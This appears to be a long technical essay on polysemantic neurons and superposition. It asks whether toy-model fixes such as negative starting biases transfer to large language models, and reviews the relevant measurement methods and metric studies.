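# Whether toy-model interventions against polysemanticity transfer to large language models

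## Polysemantic neurons, toy models and what transfer would mean

A polysemantic neuron is a unit of an artificial neural network that responds to several unrelated things. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) reprints a well-known example from a 2017 article by Olah and colleagues, a neuron that fires for two types of animal face and for car bodies. A neuron that responds to only one thing is monosemantic. Elhage, Hume and colleagues observed in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) that monosemantic neurons seem to be rare in large language models. This is an obstacle for mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what a network computes from its internal parts, because someone who sees a polysemantic neuron fire cannot tell which of its meanings applies.

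Researchers have changed the number of polysemantic neurons in very small networks trained on artificial data by altering the initial parameter values, penalties, noise, activation function or layer width. It is much less clear whether the same changes would work in a language model, which is far larger and whose features nobody knows in advance.

### Features, neurons and directions

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as "this text is in French". Elhage and colleagues considered three working definitions but did not settle on one. In a toy model, which is a small network trained on synthetic data, the experimenter chooses the features, so the problem of defining them does not arise.

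A layer of a network holds its current state as a list of numbers, and features typically correspond to directions in the space of such lists. It makes sense to call the individual numbers "neurons" only if something in the network distinguishes them from other directions, usually an activation function, which is a nonlinear function applied to each number separately. The most common one in toy models is the ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. Transformers, the architecture of current language models, have such neurons in their MLP layers. They also have a residual stream, the running vector that every layer reads from and adds to. No activation function acts on that vector's separate coordinates, so one could rotate the whole space, undo the rotation in the weights that read from it, and have the same model. It therefore makes little sense to ask whether a single coordinate of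 the residual stream is polysemantic.

Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents two features, "is in French" with strength *f*₁ and "mentions a dog" with strength *f*₂. In the simplest arrangement, the first neuron holds *f*₁ and the second holds *f*₂, so both are monosemantic. Rotating the two feature directions by 45 degrees makes the first neuron hold (*f*₁ − *f*₂)/√2 and the second hold (*f*₁ + *f*₂)/√2, so each responds to both French and dogs. No information is lost, because adding the two neurons' values and dividing by √2 gives *f*₁, while subtracting the first from the second and dividing by √2 gives *f*₂. The feature directions are still at right angles to each other, but they no longer line up with the neurons.

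A plane has room for only two directions at right angles, so a third feature must overlap with at least one of the others. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the case of three directions spread evenly at 120 degrees. If only the French feature is active, with strength *t*, a readout along the three directions gives *t* for French and −*t*/2 for each of the others. These two errors, caused by the overlap, are called interference. A ReLU after the readout sets them to zero, which makes the answer exactly right. But if all three features are active with equal strength, the three directions cancel, the layer holds only zeros, and no decoder can distinguish this input from an empty one. The scheme works as long as features seldom occur together, a condition called low feature density.

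This is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. Superposition concerns the angles between features, whereas polysemanticity concerns the angles between features and neurons. When two neurons represent three features, at least one neuron must be polysemantic, but the rotated pair shows that neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) makes the same point about layers with exactly as many features as neurons.

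If the layer applies a ReLU to its neurons, the rotated pair does lose some information, because the ReLU sets negative values of *f*₁ − *f*₂ to zero. Rotation can therefore lose information in an MLP layer, though not in the residual stream, and this is the main reason to expect features to line up with MLP neurons at all.

Whether a neuron counts as polysemantic also depends on which features count as "unrelated". A neuron that fires for both senses of "bank" looks polysemantic if each meaning is treated as a separate feature, but it may be responding to a single feature, the word itself. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) raises this as a confound in work on language models, where researchers always have to guess what the features are.

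### Shortage and chance

The older explanation of polysemantic neurons is that a layer has fewer neurons than the data has features, so it cannot give each feature its own neuron. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) states this pigeonhole argument in general form. The network could drop the surplus features, but sharing neurons often produces less error. Suppose two features, each either 0 or 1 and each active with probability *p*, must be represented in a single dimension. A network that keeps one and ignores the other has an expected squared error of *p*. A network that stores one as a positive value and the other as a negative value goes wrong only when both are active, and its total expected error is 2*p*². Sharing therefore has the lower error whenever *p* is below one half. If *p* is 1/64, the error is 1/64 without sharing and 1/2,048 with it.

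*Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues, 2022) treats a network as allocating a fraction of a dimension to each feature. In its toy model, when many features differ in importance, the best allocation tends to give each of the most important features its own dimension, make less important features share dimensions, and leave out the least important.

The other explanation is chance. *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (Lecomte et al., 2024) showed that polysemantic neurons can appear even when there are ample neurons for every feature, and called this incidental polysemanticity. Training starts from random weights, so some neuron will by luck respond slightly more to dogs than the others do, and gradient descent amplifies that lead. The same neuron may also respond most to airplanes. If something in the training favours sparse activity, each feature ends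 up on a single neuron, and this neuron then represents both dogs and airplanes.

If polysemanticity comes from a shortage of neurons, removing it must make a network worse at some of what it does. Elhage and colleagues could remove superposition from their toy models with an L1 penalty on the hidden activations, a term in the loss proportional to the sum of their absolute values, but the loss on the task went up because the network dropped its less important features. They expected a small reduction in superposition to raise the loss very little, since the loss is nearly flat around the optimum. If polysemanticity comes from chance, the same network could avoid it at no extra loss, and different starting values or a different training schedule might be enough to get there. *Incidental polysemanticity*, a preliminary write-up, adds that a chance collision may even leave the network stuck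 at a worse solution than it could have reached.

How much extra neurons help also depends on the cause of polysemanticity. If the only cause is a shortage of neurons, having as many neurons as features solves the problem, though it takes more compute. Collisions that happen by chance persist, by the same write-up's estimate, until the number of neurons approaches the square of the number of features.

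It would be useful to know which explanation accounts for most polysemantic neurons in a language model. *Incidental polysemanticity* lists this as an open question, and a 2026 survey by Shi and colleagues found that nobody had measured the relative contributions in a trained model. The survey notes that Bereska and Gavves adopt shortage as a working hypothesis, which seems to be no more than a reasonable guess.

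### The toy networks

The basic model of Elhage and colleagues compresses a list *x* of *n* feature values and then tries to reconstruct it. Each value is zero with a fixed probability and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. A matrix *W* maps the list to *m* numbers, with *m* smaller than *n*, and the network's reconstruction is ReLU(*W*ᵀ*Wx* + *b*), where *b* is a bias, a constant added to each output. The loss is the squared error, weighted by an importance that the experimenters assign to each feature.

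In one run they used 20 features and 5 dimensions, with each feature 0.7 times as important as the one before. Without the ReLU, the network always kept only the five most important features. With the ReLU, it did the same when features were dense. As the features became sparser, it began to store more than five, at first in pairs that point in exactly opposite directions, as in the calculation above.

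That network has no activation function on its middle layer and therefore no neurons in the strict sense. When Elhage and colleagues added one to a model with 10 features and 5 neurons, many neurons represented a single feature each, and more became polysemantic as the data became sparser. They also trained 40 neurons to compute the absolute values of 100 features. Many of those neurons had a large weight for one feature and small weights for a few others. Such a neuron looks monosemantic to anyone who inspects only its strongest activations, and Elhage and colleagues noted that researchers had already seen this pattern in language models.

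*Toy Models of Superposition* considers it likely that superposition, and the coexistence of monosemantic and polysemantic neurons, will carry over to real networks. It is much less confident that the geometric patterns and the course of training will.

Neurons are scarce in these experiments. In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022) wanted to vary the number of neurons independently of everything else. Most of the interventions on starting values and width are based on their design.

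There are 512 features. In each sample every feature is active with probability 1/64, so that 8 are active on average, and an active feature has a random strength between 0 and 1. A fixed random matrix *P* projects the list *f* of 512 values down to 64 numbers, and these 64 numbers are all that the network receives. It has one layer of neurons, 1,024 in the standard version, and must recover the original 512 values:

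*x* = *Pf*,  *h* = ReLU(*L*₁*x* + *b*),  *y* = *L*₂*h*

Here *x* is the input, *h* the neuron activations and *y* the output. Training adjusts the weights *L*₁ and *L*₂ and the biases *b* to minimise the squared distance between *y* and *f*. The authors tried two variations on the task. In one, the network must output a different random projection of the same features, and in the other it must output their absolute values.

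They chose the data to resemble text in two ways: it has more features than input dimensions, and each feature is rare. In further runs, the features also differed greatly in frequency, following a power law.

The network's input is in superposition by construction, with 512 features sharing 64 dimensions. The neurons take their input from this compressed vector somewhat as an MLP layer reads from the residual stream. There are two neurons for every feature, so no shortage forces them to be polysemantic. Many were polysemantic anyway, and networks trained with different learning rates reached the same loss with very different numbers of monosemantic neurons. The toy result is attractive because it suggests that some polysemanticity is an avoidable effect of training, which could be corrected without increasing the loss.

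The authors expected their approach to work in a broader set of models, at least for tasks that consist of detecting features in a noisy mixture. The assumption of two neurons per feature is the weak point for a language model. Elhage and colleagues noted that language models contain information about people so obscure that their names presumably appear less than once in a million tokens (the words and word fragments the models process). A model with features this specific may well have more features than neurons.

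### What would count as transfer

Suppose one of these interventions raises the share of monosemantic neurons in a language model from 5 to 7 percent. The effect has the same direction as in the toy model. That is useful for a theory of where polysemantic neurons come from, but it does not settle whether anyone should train a model that way.

To count as transfer, the effect must be usefully large at matched loss, meaning between two models that predict equally well. Otherwise an intervention could pass the test by making a network drop half its features, which would leave it with cleaner neurons but worse predictions. Matched loss is simple to check in the network of Jermyn and colleagues, because every batch of data is new and so the training loss is also the loss on unseen data. But in a language model, a small difference in loss can reflect a good deal of lost knowledge about rare subjects.

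In a third, more demanding sense, an intervention transfers if it makes the whole model easier to understand. Elhage and colleagues cared about superposition mainly because they hoped to list all of a model's features and so make claims about what it will never do. Making neurons more monosemantic does not necessarily help with this. In the toy network, the input stays in superposition however monosemantic the neurons become. In a language model, features that no longer share a neuron in one layer may still be mixed in another layer or in the residual stream.

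A direct test of transfer applies the toy model's intervention to a language model, for instance by initializing the biases of its MLP layers to negative values and counting the monosemantic neurons after training. An analogous test uses a different intervention with the same aim, such as a new activation function. Success in an analogous test shows that cleaner neurons are possible in language models, but failure doesn't rule out the toy intervention, which may work through a different mechanism.

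Other studies measure whether a language model is in the regime that a toy model assumes, without intervening on it. Shi and colleagues describe one by Liu and colleagues (2025), whose toy model predicts that under strong superposition the loss falls in proportion to 1/*m*, where *m* is the width. Across open-weight language models the fitted exponent was 0.91 ± 0.04, close to the predicted 1. But the analysis treated each token as one feature and looked for superposition only in the output layer, so it provides little evidence about MLP neurons. A study of the Pythia language models by Gurnee and colleagues (2023), described in the same survey, is more relevant to those neurons. In early layers, single neurons responded to a particular two-word compound and also to unrelated phrases, but the summed activations of three neurons identified one compound almost perfectly. Gurnee and colleagues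 interpreted this as a sign of superposition, though they did not try to show that the layer holds more features than neurons.

Measurements like these can rule out an intervention by showing that a language model lacks a condition the toy result depends on, but they cannot show that the intervention works. Most of the evidence from language models comes from such measurements and from analogous tests, and direct tests are scarce.

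## How polysemanticity is measured when the features are known and when they are not

In a toy model, the experimenter can switch on one feature at a time and record how each neuron responds. Jermyn and colleagues turned these responses into a score. Let *h*(*F*ⱼ) be a neuron's activation when feature *j* has strength 1 and every other feature is zero. The neuron's monosemanticity is

*r* = maxⱼ *h*(*F*ⱼ) / (δ + Σⱼ max(0, *h*(*F*ⱼ)))

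This measure is the neuron's response to its strongest feature, divided by the sum of its positive responses to all features. The constant δ = 10⁻¹⁰ in the denominator only prevents division by zero when a neuron never fires. Leaving out negative responses matters for activation functions such as GeLU, which can give an inactive neuron a value slightly below zero.

A neuron that responds to a single feature scores 1, and one that responds equally to *k* features scores 1/*k*. A neuron with responses 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 scores 0.9/(0.9 + 0.05 + 0.05) = 0.9. Jermyn and colleagues call a neuron monosemantic if it scores above 0.999, so this one is polysemantic. It would pass only if its two smaller responses added up to no more than 0.0009. They describe the exact threshold as arbitrary, but it makes little difference in their networks because many neurons score almost exactly 1. In one network,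 508 of the 512 features had at least one neuron above the threshold, and the other four had neurons that scored between 0.9 and 0.999.

Other definitions treat small responses more leniently. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello, 2026) defines a unit's polysemanticity as one minus the largest squared cosine between the unit's direction and any feature direction. If the three features lie at right angles, a unit with components 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 has a polysemanticity of 1 − 0.81/0.815, or about 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. The same unit therefore clearly fails the stricter test but scores almost perfectly on this one, even though the features are known.

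Jermyn and colleagues' score also tests features only one at a time. Suppose a neuron has a bias of −0.5, and two unwanted features each add 0.3 to its input. Neither feature alone makes the neuron fire, so both count as zero in the score. Together they add 0.6, which is enough to make it fire. The score also doesn't depend on how often each feature occurs, which matters if a neuron's weaker responses are to very common features.

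Nobody can compute this score for a language model, because the sum in the denominator runs over all features and researchers have no complete list of them. They also cannot switch on one feature by itself, since a sentence in French also has a topic and a tone. Guessing the list helps little, because the score depends on the guess. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (messages that browsers send to web servers) and Korean text. If it responded equally to all four, its score would be 0.25, but a researcher whose list included only Korean would compute a score of 1. A list that is too fine makes the score too low. A neuron that responds equally to all dogs scores 1 if "dog" is one feature, but 0.1 if the list has ten breeds instead.

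### Substitutes for the missing features

When the features are not known, the most direct substitute is to have people read the text on which a neuron fires. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, did this to test SoLU, an activation function designed to make neurons more monosemantic. For each neuron, a rater saw about 20 snippets of text containing tokens on which it fired strongly, shaded to show how strongly. The rater looked for a pattern for one to two minutes and marked the neuron as interpretable if a single rule or category, such as the word "apple" or any phrase about music, explained at least 80 percent of the strongest firings. The raters were some of the authors, but they did not know which model a neuron came from. They rated 60 neurons from each model at five model sizes. At most sizes, about 60 percent of the neurons were interpretable with SoLU and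 about 35 percent without it.

A quick reading like this can miss a subtle pattern or accept a wrong one. The raters saw few examples where a neuron did not activate, so they could not easily tell whether a supposed music neuron failed to activate on half of all phrases about music. They also differed in strictness. One rater judged about 20 percent of the ordinary models' neurons interpretable, compared with about 40 percent for the other two, apparently in part because this rater was less willing to ignore weak activations.

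Weak activations later became the main reason to doubt the method. The strongest examples only show whether a neuron is monosemantic when it fires strongly. Elhage and colleagues had hoped that this would indicate whether the neuron is monosemantic in general, but in a caveat added after publication, they wrote that further experiments had made them more pessimistic, at least when one tries to optimise for clean strong activations.

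The neuron with responses 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 shows the problem. Suppose its three features are equally common, never occur together, and vary evenly in strength between 0 and 1. Two thirds of its firings then come from the two weaker features, but these firings never exceed 0.05. The top 20 examples therefore all show the main feature, and the rater accepts a neuron that fails on the toy score. An intervention could raise the share of neurons rated interpretable simply by producing more neurons like this one, whose other features cause only weak activations that later layers can still use. Elhage and colleagues concluded that their ratings are probably not a good guide for experiments aimed at creating monosemantic models.

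One remedy is to read examples from the whole range of activations. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024), a study of a vision model, draws examples at random from ten equal intervals between zero and the highest observed activation. For the neuron above, the lowest interval (0 to 0.09) contains every firing caused by the two minor features and only a tenth of those caused by the main one, so 20 out of 21 examples in it would show something other than the main feature. This method takes more reading, and someone still has to decide how much weight to give the lowest interval.

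Many researchers now have a language model read a unit's examples and describe what the unit responds to. A model then uses the description to predict when the unit will fire, and the score measures how accurate the predictions are. A polysemantic unit can still score well, because a description such as "French text or dogs" would predict the firing of a neuron that responds to both. And if the first model sees only the examples that activate the unit most strongly, its descriptions will have the same fault as the human ratings.

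Researchers mostly apply automated scoring to sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to rewrite a model's activations as sparse sums of learned directions. Each direction has its own unit, and researchers hope these units are more monosemantic than the model's neurons. Shi and colleagues describe a control experiment by Korznikov and colleagues (2026), who kept part of the autoencoder at or near its random starting values and trained the rest. These autoencoders scored 0.87 on automated interpretability, and fully trained ones scored 0.90. A high score is therefore weak evidence that the learned directions are the model's real features.

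A third substitute is to train a sparse autoencoder on a layer and measure how much its directions overlap. This measures superposition, so it misses polysemantic neurons like the rotated French-and-dog pair, whose feature directions do not overlap. Bricken and colleagues trained models with activations so sparse that only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules out superposition, and found that individual neurons could still be polysemantic.

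The amount of overlap also depends on how many directions the researcher chooses. Shi and colleagues review a bound showing that the average squared cosine between pairs of *n* unit-length directions in *m* dimensions is at least (*n* − *m*)/(*m*(*n* − 1)). Bricken and colleagues focused on an autoencoder with 4,096 directions for a layer of 512 neurons. For those sizes, the root-mean-square cosine cannot fall below 0.041, and random directions would give about 0.044. Choosing 8,192 directions would give a different minimum for the same language model.

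The directions a sparse autoencoder finds may also be wrong. The survey describes another experiment by Korznikov and colleagues, in which there were 3,200 known true directions in a 100-dimensional space. Two common types of sparse autoencoder explained about 67 percent of the variance in the activations but came close to only 3 of those directions. Computing the toy-model score with an autoencoder's directions in place of the true features would therefore introduce errors of this kind into the score.

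The last substitute is the size of the smallest circuit, meaning the fewest units that can perform a given task when the experimenter disables the rest. If every neuron had one meaning, a narrow task should need only a few of them. Shi and colleagues report, from work by Marks and colleagues (2025), that about 100 autoencoder units explained most of a small model's behavior on subject-verb agreement, while explaining half of it took about 1,500 neurons. But the smaller circuit also relied on the part of the activations that the autoencoder failed to reconstruct, and removing that part from the residual stream severely disrupted the model.

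A more basic problem with circuit size as a measure of polysemanticity is that it only reflects what units do on the chosen task. A neuron that responds to both plural nouns and Korean text looks monosemantic in a circuit for English subject-verb agreement, because the test sentences contain no Korean. A small circuit shows that few units matter for that task, but not what else those units do.

### Two studies of the metrics

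Two papers from 2026 examined whether existing metrics measure what they are supposed to. The first mainly concerns neurons in MLP layers, and the second concerns only sparse autoencoders.

In *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, Ait Hou and Hwa asked how much apparent polysemanticity comes from words with several meanings. They took 407 such words from text in which people had marked each word's sense. They then compared MLP activations between pairs of sentences that used the same word or different words, with the same meaning or different meanings. If neurons mostly responded to meaning, two synonyms should activate more similar sets of neurons than "bank" in its two senses.

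The opposite happened in all nine models they tested, which ranged from 110 million to 70 billion parameters. In the largest, the average cosine similarity was 0.117 for the same word with different meanings and 0.076 for different words with the same meaning. Ait Hou and Hwa divide this kind of gap by the difference in similarity between pairs that share both word and meaning, which are the most similar, and pairs that share neither, which are the least. In GPT-2, an older and much smaller model, the ratio fell from 0.74 in the first layer to 0.29 in the last, so word form matters most near the input, as one would expect. The comparison may somewhat exaggerate the importance of word form, because synonyms rarely mean exactly the same thing.

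Ait Hou and Hwa then applied standard polysemanticity scores to their sentences. For neurons that these scores flagged as polysemantic, about 57 percent of the pairs of inputs that activated them shared a word form. That figure applies only to inputs with ambiguous words, because the dataset contains no others. Correcting the scores for GPT-2 reclassified 6.5 percent of the flagged neurons in one middle layer and an average of 10.4 percent across layers. They consider this a lower bound, since the correction covered only the 50 clearest word-form neurons for each word. Still, most of the flagged neurons stayed flagged, so shared word forms do not fully explain polysemanticity in language models.

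Sparse autoencoders had the same problem. Between 18 and 36 percent of the units active for an ambiguous word responded about equally to both senses, and an autoencoder with four times as many units did no better. One unit was automatically labeled "intensifying adjectives and adverbs describing sound or scale" but fired on 47.5 percent of all inputs.

In a test of transfer, this confound distorts the absolute count of polysemantic neurons more than the difference between two models, provided both models handle word forms in the same way. An intervention might change how a model handles them, for instance by moving word recognition from one layer to another. A researcher who measured only one of those layers could then mistake the move for a change in polysemanticity.

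Mencattini and colleagues describe a sparse autoencoder by its rate, the average number of units active at once, and its distortion, the average squared error of its reconstruction. Stricter limits on rate and distortion leave fewer autoencoders to choose from, so the least polysemantic one left is at least as polysemantic as before. This holds for any definition of polysemanticity, so they argue that a valid metric has to show the same tradeoff.

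To test this, they compared pairs of autoencoders in which one had a rate and distortion no higher than the other's. The metric should not rate that autoencoder as less polysemantic than the other. A perfect metric would misorder none of the pairs, and a random one would misorder half. They also computed a rank correlation over all the autoencoders, which should be close to +1. The data came from SAEBench, a public benchmark, and covered nine metrics and two types of autoencoder trained on activations from the language model Gemma.

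Automated explanation did worst, getting the order wrong in 89 percent of pairs for TopK autoencoders and 99 percent for ReLU autoencoders. On the TopK autoencoders, only two metrics agreed with the prediction even weakly. One measures how well a few units detect a named concept (35 percent wrong, correlation 0.19), and the other measures how often a concept is split among several units (44 percent wrong, correlation 0.21). A third metric was barely better than chance at 48 percent wrong, and the remaining six were worse than chance. On the ReLU autoencoders, no metric had both an error rate below 50 percent and a positive correlation.

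These results are a good reason to distrust the metrics, but they don't quite refute them. The mathematical argument concerns the least polysemantic autoencoder within each pair of limits, while the test compares autoencoders trained for reconstruction and sparsity. A badly trained autoencoder can have a high rate, high distortion and very mixed units, and a perfectly accurate metric would then seem to rank it wrongly. Mencattini and colleagues stress that their condition is necessary but not sufficient, so a better result on the test isn't much reason to trust a metric either.

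### What a fair test must hold fixed

The loss must match, but two language models rarely have exactly the same loss on unseen text. The experimenter can express a small difference in terms of model size, as Elhage and colleagues did by estimating how much larger or smaller an ordinary model with the same loss would be. They also tested their models separately on tasks such as arithmetic and trivia questions, since an unchanged average loss can hide a decline in one area.

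Both models should also use the same amount of compute, because the extra compute that a wider layer needs could instead have trained an ordinary model to a lower loss. The length of training should match too. When Jermyn and colleagues gave their features very unequal frequencies, the number of monosemantic neurons kept rising well after the loss had levelled off. So one model may have more monosemantic neurons than another with equal loss only because it trained for longer.

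A single pair of models is not enough because chance collisions depend on the starting weights, so the number of polysemantic neurons can vary with the random seed. The evaluation also adds noise. Shi and colleagues cite an audit by Chanin (2026), who repeated the SAEBench evaluations with different seeds on an unchanged autoencoder and found standard deviations between 0.2 and 23 percent of the score, depending on the metric. By Chanin's rule, two scores from single runs must differ by about 3.93 standard deviations to count as reliably different, which is about 90 percent of the score for the noisiest metric.

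Human ratings need large samples for a similar reason. With 60 neurons per model, a rise from 35 to 60 percent is easy to detect, but a rise from 5 to 7 percent is not. By the usual formula, an experimenter would need about 2,200 neurons from each model for an 80 percent chance of detecting the smaller rise. At one to two minutes per neuron, rating them all would take 70 to 150 hours.

The metric should not be something the intervention directly optimises. If a penalty reduces the number of active neurons, counting active neurons only shows that the penalty worked. If an activation function suppresses weak responses, the strongest examples are the wrong ones to examine. Blind ratings of examples from the whole activation range are probably the best current option, although they depend on what each rater accepts as a single meaning.

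## Negative starting biases and high learning rates

Jermyn and colleagues trained toy networks at different learning rates, which control how far each training step moves the weights. Higher rates led to far more monosemantic neurons at the same loss or, if anything, a slightly lower one. At the highest rate, 503 of the 512 features each had exactly one monosemantic neuron, and another five had two.

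The networks also solved the task in different ways. In the low-rate networks, most polysemantic neurons fired for most of the 512 features, so they were not distinguishing a few easily confused features. Jermyn and colleagues tried several methods to find out what these neurons compute, including measuring their similarity and clamping them to fixed values, but none worked. They could explain the most monosemantic networks in some detail, including their remaining polysemantic neurons.

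They weakly believe that the two kinds of network sit in separate minima of the loss, with no path of equal loss between them. If there were such a path, they would expect the number of monosemantic neurons to keep drifting after the loss levelled off. This evidence is indirect, since they did not look for a path. If they are right, early training largely determines which kind of network results, and an experimenter can influence the result by choosing the starting values.

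Monosemantic neurons had moderately negative biases and polysemantic ones had positive biases. This suggested starting training with negative biases. Higher learning rates also made biases more negative on average, including in runs where feature frequencies followed a power law.

### How a negative bias filters out interference

Suppose a neuron's input weights point along the direction of the feature "is in French". If the 512 directions are random and have length 1, any two of them overlap by roughly ±1/√64, or ±1/8. About eight other features are active at a time, and their overlaps with the French direction add up at random. A strength drawn evenly between 0 and 1 has a mean square of 1/3, so the typical size of the sum is √(8 × 1/3 × 1/64), or about 0.2. With no bias, this interference would make the neuron fire on about half of all inputs that contain no French. A bias of −0.4 would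 prevent this on all but a few percent of those inputs, but the neuron would also not fire on French weaker than 0.4.

The trained networks roughly fit this account. At a feature density of 1/64, the monosemantic neurons began to respond at an input strength of about 0.4. At a density of 1/256, where the same calculation gives interference of about 0.1, they began to respond at about 0.3. When a feature had two monosemantic neurons, the second was useful because a single ReLU can change the slope of the output only once, whereas two can give zero for weak inputs, a steep rise for ambiguous ones and nearly the true strength for strong ones.

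This estimate also shows that even in a toy model, a neuron classed as "monosemantic" can respond to other features. French is active in 1.6 percent of inputs and stronger than 0.4 in about 1 percent. Interference exceeds 0.4 in perhaps 2 or 3 percent, so the neuron may fire more often without French than with it, though usually weakly. It can still get a perfect score because features are tested one at a time. Someone looking at the weak activations of such a neuron in a language model would probably call it polysemantic.

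### The intervention step by step

Jermyn and colleagues initialized the biases to small random values, as usual, and then subtracted 1 from each. With biases this negative, almost no neuron can fire. A ReLU that outputs zero has zero slope, so no gradient passes through it and training stalls.

To get training started, they applied weight decay to the biases alone. The decay pulls each bias toward zero until some inputs exceed the threshold, and the neurons that fire then receive gradients and learn normally. They switched the decay off for the last half of training so that the final network would be a minimum of the loss without the decay term.

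They also explained how large the shift has to be. The starting weights have size 1/√*d* and random signs, where *d* is the input dimension, and feature strengths lie between 0 and 1, so a neuron's typical input at the start is on the order of √*ε*, where *ε* is the feature density. For *ε* = 1/64 this is 0.125, which agrees with the estimate of 0.2 above up to a constant factor. If the shift is much smaller, the random weights determine when a neuron fires, and it starts out responding to a wide mixture of features. If the shift is larger, the neuron does not fire at first. As its bias rises, it probably responds first to the features that best match its random weights, and learning can then strengthen that match before the neuron responds to other features.

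The experiments showed a cutoff at a starting bias of about −√*ε*. Below it, 30 to 50 percent of the neurons became monosemantic, or 0.6 to 1 monosemantic neuron per feature, and the exact starting bias made little difference. The share dropped quickly above the cutoff.

With a shift of −1, networks at every learning rate tested became highly monosemantic, with loss comparable to that of networks without the shift. They did about as well as the best run with an L1 penalty on activations. More elaborate schedules, such as adjusting each bias according to how often its neuron fires, did no better than plain decay. At the highest learning rate, 0.03, some neurons kept large negative biases and rarely activated.

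### Weak points within the toy tasks

Even the most monosemantic networks kept about as many polysemantic neurons as they had input dimensions, with 33 neurons for 32 dimensions, 65 for 64, and 130 for 128. Jermyn and colleagues found that these neurons together pass the 64-dimensional input through almost unchanged, which raises each output slightly in proportion to the strength of its feature. This helps because a feature that looks weak may still be present, so the best guess for its value is a little above zero. With 512 features, a linear map through 64 dimensions can reproduce only one eighth (64/512) of each feature on average, which is consistent with the measured slopes of 0.09 to 0.16. Such a map gains nothing from having more neurons than input dimensions, and Jermyn and colleagues could not explain why the count was always slightly higher.

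If a linear path through the MLP layers is similarly useful in a language model, the model may keep polysemantic neurons to provide it, whatever its initial biases. In a layer with four times as many neurons as input dimensions, a band of this width would take up a quarter of the neurons. But a transformer's residual stream already carries information past each MLP layer unchanged, so a language model may have less need for such a path.

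The activation function also matters. GeLU is a smooth relative of ReLU that reaches its minimum at an input near −0.75. With GeLU, the number of monosemantic neurons peaked sharply at a starting bias of about −1, whereas with ReLU any sufficiently negative bias worked. The peak moved slightly with the learning rate, and the authors did not know what caused it. They recommended starting near −1 and scaling the weights so that a neuron's input is small compared with the bias. They also tried SoLU, which was designed to make neurons easier to interpret, but it behaved so differently that they stopped without clear results.

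When the task was changed so that the network had to output absolute values, a starting bias of −1 was not always enough. Several runs ended up largely polysemantic and needed a higher learning rate or slower decay as well. Jermyn and colleagues suspect that this task takes longer to learn, so fast decay moves the biases out of the useful negative range before the neurons have settled on features. Rarer features need slower decay for a similar reason. However, the more monosemantic networks had lower loss on this task.

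The paper calls its method somewhat fragile because the decay must be slow relative to learning. A language model learns common words early and obscure facts very late, so no single decay rate is slow relative to the learning of all its features. The toy runs with power-law frequencies succeeded, which is some reassurance, but their 512 features cover a much smaller range of frequencies than text does. A penalty that pulls biases toward a negative value throughout training might avoid the problem. In preliminary toy runs, it produced more monosemantic networks than starting the biases at zero, though the right strength for the penalty was still unsettled.

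### Negative biases in trained language models

Some evidence suggests that negative biases go with more interpretable neurons in language models too. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) compared versions of GPT-2 trained from five random seeds and looked for neurons that fire on the same text across them. Between 1 and 5 percent of neurons had such counterparts, and these neurons were usually easy to interpret. They typically had large negative biases and fired rarely compared with other neurons in the same layer. The same held in a small Pythia model.

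This fits the toy result, but it is only a correlation. A neuron that detects something rare needs a negative bias to stay inactive otherwise, so the bias may result from what the neuron has learned. The study also selected neurons for being consistent across seeds, which is not the same as being monosemantic.

*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), which found compound-word neurons in Pythia, suggests that negative biases may instead support polysemanticity in language models. It treats large input weights combined with large negative biases as a sign of superposition, and found this combination mainly in early layers. Suppose the words "social" and "security" each add 1 to a neuron's input, and its bias is −1.5. The neuron then fires only when both words are present. The same neuron can also detect "prime factors", and since "prime security" hardly ever occurs in text, the two uses rarely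 interfere. The negative bias filters out interference as it does in the toy network, but here it helps a polysemantic neuron. Negative starting biases could therefore make some early-layer neurons better at representing many word pairs at once.

### Missing biases, gates and normalisation

Many current language models have no biases to shift. NVIDIA's report *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes a 120-billion-parameter model with no bias terms in its linear layers, and *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes a smaller model that also omits them. *SiameseNorm* (2026) lists the same choice for a 1.3-billion-parameter OLMo-type model. These examples cover only two model families, so they do not show that every developer has dropped biases.

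An experimenter could put the biases back by adding one parameter per neuron. In the OLMo-type model, that would add 8,192 parameters to each MLP layer, which already has about 50 million weights. A model without biases can learn an equivalent if part of its residual stream stays nearly constant across tokens and the neurons take input from that part. But that part has to develop during training, so the experimenter cannot use it to set a bias at the start.

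Gated neurons are a harder problem. The OLMo-type model uses SwiGLU, and so do the models in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), though in a modified form. In its standard form, a SwiGLU neuron computes

*h* = SiLU(*g*) × *u*,  with SiLU(*g*) = *g*/(1 + *e*^(−*g*))

where *g* and *u* are two different weighted sums of the same input. Subtracting 1 from *g* does not silence this neuron. SiLU(−1) is about −0.27, and the curve is fairly flat there, so for small variations in *g* the output is roughly −0.27*u*. The neuron then behaves much like a linear unit, and linear units have no reason to line up with features. To nearly close the gate, *g* has to be around −5, where SiLU is about −0.03. Shifting *u* doesn't work either, because a negative *u* only reverses the sign of the output.

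Nemotron 3 Nano's neurons have no such gate. They square the output of a ReLU, which is exactly zero for negative inputs, so adding a negative bias could keep them inactive. However, they would become active more slowly than ordinary ReLU neurons, because the slope of a squared ReLU is close to zero just above the threshold.

Normalisation changes how large the offset must be. Most of these models apply RMSNorm, which divides a vector by its root-mean-square value, before each MLP layer. Without learned scaling factors, the squared length of the result equals the width *d*, which *Activation-Adjacent Layer Normalization* (2026) uses in its proofs. The models in *DepthBench* (2026) started with random weights of standard deviation 0.02, the default in the software used to train them. A neuron's input at the start of training therefore has a standard deviation of 0.02√*d*. The table compares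 this with the toy network, where an offset of −1 is about 4.9 times the size of the typical input.

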